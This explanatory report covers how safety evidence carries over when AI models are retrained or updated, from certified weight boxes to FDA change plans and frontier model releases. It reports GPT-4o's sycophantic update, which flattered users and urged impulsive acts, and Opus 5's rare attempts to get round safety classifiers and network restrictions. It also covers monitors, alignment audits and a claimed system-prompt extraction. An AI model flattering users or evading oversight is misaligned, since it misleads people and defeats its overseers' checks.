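Re-assurance can be local only if a change stays on one side of a boundary and the contract at that boundary covers everything the other side relies on. The boundary between a detector and the brake controller can meet these conditions, because retraining the detector does not alter the controller's code. The situations in CUBICS have no such boundary between them. Retraining the detector on foggy images changes weights that it also uses on clear days, so all its guarantees need new evidence.

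A general-purpose network has the same problem on a larger scale. Fine-tuning can adjust many weights at once, and the network uses those weights for many different tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on legal documents can't assume that its medical answers will stay the same. Keeping most of the layers fixed doesn't solve this, because every answer still passes through the layers that changed.

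A developer can limit which users a retraining affects by leaving the original weights unchanged and putting the new ones in an add-on that the system switches on only for those users. Everyone else gets the same model as before, so the old evidence still applies to them. The developer has to show that the switch works, and needs separate evidence for the users who get the add-on.

Alternatively, the developer can treat the whole network as one component. The main difficulty is then writing its contract, because users may ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything. Zheng and colleagues consider full verification of such models "technically remote" and say that many open-ended tasks are difficult even to specify. They would instead keep the model out of the system's trusted core by using a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor can overrule the model.

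If the safety argument relies on a monitor that checks the model's outputs, replacing the model has little effect on the argument as long as the monitor can still recognise an unsafe output. A monitor can check whether a drone's flight path stays clear of a building, but it is much harder to write a check for whether a chatbot's advice to a distressed person is harmful.

### Certifying a region of weights

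In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) certify a region of possible weights in advance, then force every later update to stay inside it. This avoids the need to work out what each change affects. One of their motives is that fine-tuning can erode a language model's safety training even when the user means no harm.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how this works. It takes a number *x* and predicts "positive" when θ*x* > 1. Training has set θ = 1, and the safety requirement is that *x* = 2 must come out positive and *x* = 0.5 negative. The first condition means that 2θ > 1, so θ must be greater than 0.5. The second means that 0.5θ ≤ 1, so θ can be at most 2. Any retraining that leaves θ in the range

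0.5 < θ ≤ 2

gives a model that still meets the requirement. It doesn't matter what data the developer used or why.

For a real model, θ stands for the full list of weights. Let φ(θ, *x*, *y*) be a penalty for the model's answer to input *x* when the right answer is *y*. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average penalty is the error rate. Let τ be the highest average penalty that the developer will accept. A locally invariant domain is a connected region *T* of possible weights that contains the current weights and satisfies

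E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ τ for every θ′ in *T*,

where E is the average over inputs from the original task. In other words, every model in the region is good enough at the old task.

If the current model meets the requirement, its weights alone count as a locally invariant domain, but a useless one, since it allows no change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest domain they can find. They cannot promise that the updated model will be good at its new task, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of new data, including data chosen by an attacker.

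**Checking a region.** Searching regions of every shape is infeasible, so the method mainly uses boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. A box contains infinitely many models, so instead of testing them one by one, interval bound propagation runs the calculation on ranges of numbers. If θ lies between 0.6 and 1.8, then for *x* = 2 the score θ*x* lies between 1.2 and 3.6, always above 1. For *x* = 0.5 it lies between 0.3 and 0.9, always below 1, so these two calculations certify every model in the box.

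In a network with several layers, the output range of each layer becomes the input range of the next. After the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible scores for all the wrong ones. If the right answer's score is still higher, no model in the box can get that example wrong. The check takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally.

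**Searching for a large box.** Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a box that makes

size of box + λ(τ − worst-case penalty)

as large as possible, where λ ≥ 0 acts as a price for breaking the requirement. This is a primal-dual search, which alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting the price. While the worst-case penalty is above τ, the price goes up, until making the box bigger is no longer worth it. When the requirement holds with room to spare, the price falls and the box can grow again. In the one-weight example, a box that extends beyond θ = 2 would allow *x* = 0.5 to come out positive. The price would then rise and push the limit back.

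This kind of search needs a penalty that changes smoothly, but accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability the model gives to the right answer. Once the search has found a box, a final check calculates the lowest accuracy any model inside it could have on the examples. A bad search may produce a needlessly small box, but the final check prevents it from producing a false guarantee.

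**Keeping updates inside the box.** The developer can now retrain the model with any algorithm, as long as each weight that leaves its interval is moved back to the nearest limit, a step called projection. If the box runs from 0.6 to 1.8 and training moves θ to 2.6, projection returns it to 1.8. Anyone who has the finished model and the list of limits can check that the weights are in the box without running any tests. But someone with a copy of the weights can also train the model without projection, and the certificate does not cover the result if it lies outside the box.

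To protect several tasks, the developer finds a box for each one and keeps the weights where all the boxes overlap. The overlap shrinks as tasks accumulate and may eventually become too small for the model to learn anything new. Stored examples from the earlier tasks help because the developer can use them to calculate a new box around the current weights.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate for the one-weight model guarantees the two answers that the developer asked for, but other answers can change within the safe range. At θ = 1, the input *x* = 0.7 comes out negative. At θ = 1.5, well inside the range, θ*x* is 1.05 and the same input comes out positive. Every input strictly between 0.5 and 2 changes its answer somewhere in the range.

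The developer can add *x* = 0.7 to the requirement, but this lowers the upper limit on θ from 2 to about 1.43. Each added example either shrinks the safe range or leaves it unchanged, so a more thorough requirement tends to leave less room for learning.

With a large random sample of examples, statistics can fill some of the gaps. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for the chance that the sample was lucky. For an error rate, *N* examples and 95% confidence, the worst-case error on the sample must be below τ by at least

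√(ln 20 / 2*N*).

With 10,000 examples, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, which is acceptable for a classifier that is allowed a 10% error rate. The stop-sign detector may miss only one sign in 10,000, and reducing the margin to 0.01 percentage points to match that limit would take about 150 million examples.

The rule of three gives a much better bound if the check finds no possible failures. Suppose the engineers choose a box, then take 30,000 fresh, independent and representative examples, and interval bounds show that no model in the box can fail on any of them. At 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 inputs can make at least one model in the box fail. Every later version in the box therefore has a failure rate below that bound, and the engineers don't need to measure how much its behaviour has changed.

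This would let test results carry over to a new version, at least for the original setting. However, the test is much harder to pass, because an example counts as a failure for the whole box if any model in it might fail on that example. The limit is also still an average over all conditions, so a model could meet it and still perform poorly in one of them, such as fog.

### Results so far

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits. They divided the ten digits into five pairs and trained a small network on one pair after another. Ordinary training makes a network forget the earlier digits, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. In the hardest version of the test, where the network had to choose between all the digits it had seen so far, the method was competitive with established ways of reducing forgetting. Unlike them, it also guaranteed a minimum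 accuracy. Accuracy still fell as the network learned more pairs.

The guarantee can leave very little room for new learning. In a separate experiment on the hardest version, the network reached an accuracy of 0.20 on its second task when the search looked only for a large box. Such a search tends to give the most freedom to weights that hardly affect the output, so a bigger box isn't necessarily more useful. When the researchers used a sample of data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free, and froze 82.5% of the weights, the average accuracy rose to 0.73. The method therefore works much better if the developer knows in advance what the model will have to learn.

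At this scale, the extra computing time is manageable. Training on two tasks took about 43 seconds, including 13 spent finding the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

To test on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task, then updated only its final part. The network was consistently more accurate than the established methods at telling animals from other things. Its guaranteed accuracy, a worst-case figure, was lower than their accuracy in practice, as expected.

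The language-model experiments changed even less of the network. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a piece of text. The researchers took embeddings from several commercial and open models and trained a single linear layer to sort them into hate speech and other text. They then updated only that layer on five other collections of text, leaving the language models frozen. During the update, the box guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the first collection. The update sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new text, but the guaranteed minimum was high enough to be useful. A similar test, also with frozen language models, began with English reviews and moved on to other languages.

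Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper and wider. Suppose the input is 1 and a weight in the first layer lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the layer's output lies in the same range. The second layer makes two copies of this output, and the third subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as if they could vary independently and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, errors like this build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to rule out failure.

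The search can compensate only by giving the early layers very narrow limits, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say may effectively freeze those layers in a sufficiently deep network. They argue that the method works in principle for models of any size, and suggest that a developer could use it to let customers fine-tune a language model without undoing its safety training. Their experiments don't test this, since they neither update a language model's own weights nor provide any guarantee about the text it writes.

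A follow-up, *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It starts with a function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading straight to an unsafe state. The method lists every state with at least one unsafe action, then finds a box of weights within which the model's preferred action is safe in all those states. After each training step, it projects the weights back into the box.

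They tested this in small grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where the model has to cross the ice without falling into a hole. Because a grid has a limited number of squares, the researchers could check every dangerous one. The guarantee held when they trained the model on a new task. When they instead used an established method that only penalises changes to important weights, the model sometimes became unsafe on the old task.

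People can rarely list every dangerous situation and every unsafe action in a real setting. Anisimov and colleagues also note that their interval bounds loosen with depth. The guarantee covers only the original task. If the holes in the ice move, a model that stays in the box will still avoid the old holes but may walk into the new ones.

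## Regulation that approves model changes in advance

Certifying a region of weights in advance is still a research method. Makers of medical devices in the United States can already get advance approval for a written plan that states which changes they will make to a model, how they will test them, and how well the new version must perform. EU law has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, and the rules for European aviation are still in development.

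### From locked algorithms to change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to apply again. In 2019, FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* explained why this requirement was awkward for software that keeps learning. The machine-learning software that FDA had cleared until then was typically "locked", meaning that it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new cases, so it might give a different result for the same scan a few months later.

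A locked algorithm can still change when its manufacturer releases an update. "Locked" also doesn't mean quite the same as having fixed weights. A chatbot with fixed weights can still answer the same question differently each time if it picks its words partly at random.

FDA sorted the likely changes into three types. Some affect only performance, such as retraining a model to find more suspicious lesions in mammograms. Others affect the inputs, such as accepting CT scans from another manufacturer's scanners. The rest affect the intended use, such as extending software for adults to children. FDA suggested reviewing a plan for future changes along with the device itself, but warned that it might need new legal powers to do so. Congress granted those powers in December 2022. A manufacturer no longer needs a new application for a change consistent with a plan FDA has approved or cleared.

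FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain. FDA has since replaced it with an edition dated 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), and FDA's summary of the new edition lists the same three parts. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance on these plans for software (Medmarc, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026).

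### What a plan contains

The first part of a plan is the description of modifications. FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each change, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make it and whether people or software will carry it out. FDA is willing to consider plans in which the software updates itself, and suggests limiting how far these updates can go. The manufacturer also has to say whether every device will get the same update. If each of 100 hospitals gets a version adapted to its own patients, there are 100 models to test and monitor.

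The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data, and should generally collect the two sets at different sites. The manufacturer also sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release that change.

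The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Comparing only with the previous version would allow performance to decline slowly. Suppose each new version is allowed to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the last. After ten updates, a device that began by detecting 90% of cases could be detecting only 70%, even though every version had passed its test.

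The third part is the impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them. A short list of changes is easier to assess, because three optional changes allow eight combinations, counting the original device, and ten allow 1,024.

A change plan avoids the problem of carrying old test results over to a new model by requiring new results for every version. FDA can approve the intended use, the test procedure and the pass marks once, because they stay fixed while the weights change.

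The drawback is that FDA doesn't see the new results before the update reaches patients. The manufacturer still produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it on file. When the manufacturer next applies for approval of something else, FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan but does not intend to review their adequacy again. Patients therefore depend more on the manufacturer's own testing.

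FDA limits how far these unreviewed changes can spread. In the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

### Which updates to an X-ray classifier need a new submission

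One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a classifier that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves worrying images up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model on new images to make it more sensitive, and extend it to more types of X-ray machine.

FDA leaves the performance figures as letters, so take some invented ones. The original classifier finds 85% of misplaced tubes. Under the plan, the manufacturer may release a retrained version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is at least 90%. It tests the new version on 500 X-rays with misplaced tubes, and the classifier finds 465 of them, or 93%. The usual approximation puts the lower end of the interval at

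0.93 − 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 500) ≈ 0.908,

so the new version passes. With 93 out of 100, the observed sensitivity would be the same, but the lower end would be about 0.880 and the version would fail. The plan therefore has to explain how the manufacturer will choose the sample size. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because a classifier that flags every image would find every misplaced tube and be useless for sorting the queue.

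To add a new type of X-ray machine, the manufacturer has to show that the classifier performs equivalently on the old and new machines. Finding no difference is not enough, since a very small test would rarely find one. Suppose the plan allows the detection rate to differ by up to five percentage points, and the classifier finds 465 of 500 misplaced tubes on the old machines and 460 of 500 on the new one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4.3 points worse on the new machine to 2.3 points better. The whole interval is within the limit, so the manufacturer can add the machine.

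| Proposed update | Result under the plan |
|---|---|
| Retraining, with 465 of 500 misplaced tubes found | Covered, if false alarms also stay within their limit |
| Retraining, with 93 of 100 found | Fails the test, so the old version stays in use |
| A new type of X-ray machine, with equivalent performance | Covered |
| Retraining, with a different method of deciding which tubes are misplaced | New submission, because the manufacturer did not follow the protocol |
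| Detecting collapsed lungs as well as misplaced tubes | New submission, because the change is not in the plan |

The fourth row adapts another FDA example, in which the maker of software for ventilator settings has to use a different reference standard from the one it promised. The maker then needs a new submission for the planned change, even though the plan included the retraining. Ignoring the protocol can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device.

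In the last row, FDA assumes that the manufacturer trains the collapsed-lung detector on the same database as the tube detector and that it is just as accurate. The collapsed-lung detector still needs a new submission. A high score on one task doesn't show how harmful errors on another would be, and missing a collapsed lung is a different hazard from missing a badly placed tube.

A plan cannot cover changes to a device's intended use, and FDA thinks most changes to the patients or conditions the device is for are too hard to assess in advance. For example, the maker of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions can extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification. But the maker needs a new submission to add a thermal camera that the plan doesn't mention, or to offer the software directly to patients.

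### Aviation and offline training

European aviation regulators do not yet approve changes to learned models in advance. The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist people or work alongside them. Supervised and unsupervised learning differ in whether the training examples come with the right answers, so covering both does not settle whether learning has to stop before an aircraft enters service. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

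A standard being written jointly by two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is more clearly limited to offline training. It focuses initially on offline supervised learning, which AMLAS also mainly covers. A manufacturer could still retrain a model trained this way on the ground.

SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard with those two reference numbers. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. That study would not necessarily extend the standard to models that learn in flight, because reinforcement learning can stop before deployment.

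### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that evaluates job applicants, to show through a conformity assessment that their systems meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), which the compliance site myctrl.tools reproduces as *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using the system.

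Under *Recital 128*, in the Act's introductory text, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes, or if a change such as a new operating system or software architecture may affect its compliance with the Act.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system or its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Suppose a provider's hiring software learns from recruiters' decisions. The provider documents how the rankings may adjust each month and sets limits on errors and on differences between groups of applicants. An update within those limits would not need a new assessment. Adapting the software to choose which employees to dismiss would change its intended purpose, so the exception would not apply.

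The effect of Article 43(4) depends largely on how precisely the provider must describe a change beforehand. If "will learn from new data" were enough, almost any later version would qualify. Unlike FDA, the Article does not require a detailed protocol with pass marks. The cases of substantial modification in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, include hiring software and a general-purpose system that gains the ability to act as an agent.

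Providers have not yet had to rely on the exception. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Whether a frontier model could have a change plan

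A change plan needs an intended use, a measurable specification, and a kind of change that the developer can foresee. The feeding-tube plan excludes collapsed lungs because detecting them is outside the classifier's intended use. A general-purpose model has no intended use that narrow. If a model is for "assisting users with any task", hardly any new ability falls outside its purpose, so a rule against changing the purpose has almost no effect.

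FDA gives the example of a patient monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to be more sensitive. The new version is no more sensitive, but it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer needs a new submission, partly because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In this example, FDA learns of the ability because the manufacturer wants to make a new claim about what the device is for. The developer of a general-purpose model may never advertise an ability to plan cyberattacks, but a user can still find it and use it.

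A general-purpose model has measurable specifications only for parts of its behaviour. A developer can set a pass mark for a coding test, or for how often the model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. FDA also expects a manufacturer to show that a change has not worsened any other aspect of the device's performance that the change might affect. For the X-ray classifier, this might mean checking the false-alarm rate and the results for a few groups of patients. Retraining a frontier model can affect its answers on any subject, and no test set represents everything its users will ask.

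The developer can usually foresee how it will change the model, but not all the effects. For example, it may know that it will run another round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks next spring. FDA wants a description of the resulting changes in performance as well as the training method, but the developer may discover some of those changes only by testing the finished model.

FDA is looking for a different approach to medical devices that use generative AI. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) suggests assessing the devices' competence through benchmarks and clinical checks, loosely modelled on how doctors are trained and evaluated. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices may accept open-ended inputs, and that they can change through their prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails as well as the underlying model.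 That makes it harder to confine them to an intended use. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper is not guidance, and US and UK regulators were still developing their frameworks in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

A narrower product built on a general-purpose model could meet all three of the missing conditions. Suppose a company uses a language model to read nurses' notes and flag adult hospital patients who may have sepsis. The product has one intended use, and its only output is a flag, so the company can measure how many cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. The foreseeable change is a move to the next version of the language model. The company runs the new version on stored notes from patients whose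 diagnoses are known, and switches only if that version meets the pass marks. Extending the product to recommend antibiotics or order blood tests would need a new submission.

This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available until the new one has passed. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. The company would also have to list its prompts and other software as things that can change, and repeat the test whenever it changes them.

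Even a good plan for the sepsis product would be no evidence that the language model is safe in other uses. The new version could pass every sepsis test and also be much better at finding security flaws in hospital computers. Adding more narrow products, each with its own plan, would not solve this problem, because the people most likely to misuse the model won't use an approved product to do it. The EU regulates general-purpose models separately, with a Code of Practice and duties for those who build or modify them.

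A frontier developer could still borrow the idea of setting a test and a limit before training begins. It might promise to release an update without a wider review only if the model scores below the limit on a test of hacking ability. But such a test is harder to trust than the one for feeding tubes. The X-ray classifier has to score high to pass, and it can't find 465 of 500 misplaced tubes without being able to detect them. The frontier model would pass with a low score, which may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or gave it too few attempts.

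## Updates made by the developer between and within releases

A chatbot can behave differently from one month to the next under the same name because its developer can change the model's weights, the system prompt, the safeguards that screen requests and answers, or the software that runs the model. Frontier developers also release models under new names every few weeks. They test each one, but they base some of their conclusions on comparisons with an older model.

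### What can change behind one name

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training and so produced a new model in the strict sense, but users still saw the name GPT-4o.

A system prompt is quicker to change than a model because it requires no training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. When it tested the model behind them, it found that some responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, and left changes to training for later releases. The fix works only where that prompt is used. Businesses that connect their own software to the model through Anthropic's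 API can write their own system prompts, so the better results on claude.ai don't show how their products will respond.

A developer can release one set of weights as two products with different safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Anthropic therefore has to state which of the two it used in each test, since it measures what the weights can do by testing Mythos 5.1 and what the public can get from them by testing Fable 5.1.

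Some safeguards also depend on the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a two-stage safeguard meant to block hacking. A probe screens all of the model's traffic by examining its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and a second model then judges whatever the probe flags. Retraining may change what those activations mean, so a developer that updates the model has to re-test the probe too.

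Other safeguards send requests to a different model, so a customer can ask for one model and get an answer from another. Most cybersecurity tasks sent to Claude Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The developer can also change these safeguards. Anthropic revised its system card for Fable 5 to describe a new version of a safeguard on frontier-model development, which passes the request to an Opus model. It also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, because the change had made the footnote irrelevant.

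Serving software matters because a language model only gives a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Suppose a model responding to a dangerous request gives 95% to a token that begins a refusal and 5% to one that begins an answer, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of refusing. At temperature *T*, the odds become 19<sup>1/*T*</sup> to 1. If an engineer raises *T* from 1 to 1.5 by mistake, the odds fall to about 7 to 1 and the chance of an answer rises from 5% to 12%, even though the weights have not changed.

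A serving fault like this could go unnoticed for some time. If it affects one server in 50, the overall rate of dangerous answers rises only from 5% to about 5.15%. A safety team that tests the model on separate servers would see no change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before launching an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the new version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and on safety tests that mostly concern direct harm by malicious users. Expert staff also spend time talking to the model. A small number of users then get the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use the old and new versions.

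OpenAI's April 2025 update generally did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI had to choose between acting on the testers' concerns and relying on the favourable results, and it decided to launch the update.

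OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

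OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They altered how the model learned from user feedback, how it used memory and how recent its data was. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

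The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured approval, and people often approve of a model that agrees with them. Enrolling more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The result was reasonable evidence that users liked the new version, but OpenAI used it as evidence that the version was fit to release.

OpenAI had a written requirement against sycophancy but no test for it. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's specification of how its models should behave has a section against sycophancy. Fortune also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. Because the weights and the prompt both changed within a few days, outsiders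 had little chance of working out how much each had contributed.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, to test for sycophancy before launch, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good.

### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's system cards from the summer of 2026 illustrate how quickly new versions arrive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, six weeks after the release of Opus 4.7. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June. Opus 5 arrived on 24 July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5.

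Anthropic repeated most kinds of test for the new Opus, as a comparison with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows.

| | Opus 5 (24 July) | Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | Low |
| Automated behavioural audit | Better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Best of any model so far |
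| AI research | Comparable to Mythos 5 | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | At or above Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every reported test |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as able to help with known weapons, but below the threshold for novel ones | The same |
| Single harmful requests | About the same as Opus 4.8 | Slightly more undesirable answers than Opus 5 |

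Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The behavioural audit tests the model in simulated situations for conduct such as deceiving users or helping with misuse. Opus 5.5 did better on the audit than Opus 5, but Anthropic rated its misalignment risk as higher.

Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of its models together. It explained in the system card for Fable 5.1 that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The change did not come from worse test results. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the Risk Report on 14 August, so Anthropic's confidence had fallen within three weeks of its "very low" rating for Opus 5. The reason for the change would seem to apply to Opus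 5 as much as to later models, although nobody had retrained it. A conclusion about a model can weaken when new information shows that the evidence was less reliable, even if the weights stay the same.

The audit also changes. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). This makes the tests more realistic, but it also means scores from different system cards are comparable only if Anthropic runs the older models through the new tests.

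Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios. This is a lot of testing for a release every few weeks, but not enough to find rare behaviour by chance. Monitoring of Opus 5 inside Anthropic found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and similar conduct, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 scenarios, 2,000 independent scenarios have about an 82% chance of missing it. The audit should do better because its designers choose situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, but how much better depends on whether they thought of the right ones.

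A new version can be safer overall but less safe for some uses. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 was safer than Opus 5 on biological weapons but less safe on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A business whose product comes close to one of these areas would learn little from the overall result.

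### Arguing from one release to the next

Anthropic's alignment rating for Opus 5 relies heavily on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no more worrying signs of misalignment. It also argued that Opus 5's ability to act covertly gives no reason to be less confident in it than in earlier models. Anthropic therefore concluded that Opus 5 poses no more risk than it had already assessed for Fable 5 and, before that, for Mythos Preview.

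This kind of comparison can carry a conclusion over to a very different model, as long as every relevant difference is in the safe direction. Counting old test results can't do this, because the bound *p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 3/*n* + ε is useful only if the two versions behave almost identically. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with the older Mythos Preview as well as with recent models, which guards against a slow decline, as FDA's comparison with the original device does.

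The hard part is showing that every relevant difference is in the safe direction. In tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without being detected, Opus 5 succeeded more often than some recent models and less often than Mythos Preview. A model can also be weaker overall but stronger at the one capability that matters for a particular harm.

For biological weapons, Anthropic used only automated tests on Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. It did not bring in experts to probe the model or run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. But on a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 on most of the tests of biological sequence design and prediction. The automated tests alone could not show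 that Opus 5 was the weaker model.

Anthropic therefore looked to other evidence, including a small set of experiments in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. The model had to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical protein GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Anthropic gave an early snapshot of Opus 5 (a copy of the weights saved during training) two attempts. In one, it stopped trying to avoid GDF-11 and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours. The model got stuck checking its own work in both attempts.

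The experiments help show how Opus 5 fails, but there were only three runs. If the two models were equally good and exactly one run succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done these experiments at scale. The weakness they revealed might also disappear in a later version, so the argument has to be rechecked for each release. Anthropic considered this kind of evidence again for Opus 5.5, and reported that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons.

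In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi accepted a similar comparison between that model and Mythos, but regretted that Anthropic had used it to skip some manual testing, because regular practice is valuable in itself. There is also a risk that a developer might hold back a powerful model because it is dangerous, then argue that its next model needs no extra precautions because the powerful one already exists. thezvi did not think this had happened with Opus 4.8, but considered it a pattern to watch for.

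For its AI research tests, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 that it judged to be representative of the final model. The system card therefore relies on the frozen-model assumption for these results. For the automated biology tests, Anthropic ran several snapshots and reported the highest score. Taking the maximum is a sensible precaution when estimating what a model might be able to do, because it doesn't depend on any one snapshot being typical.

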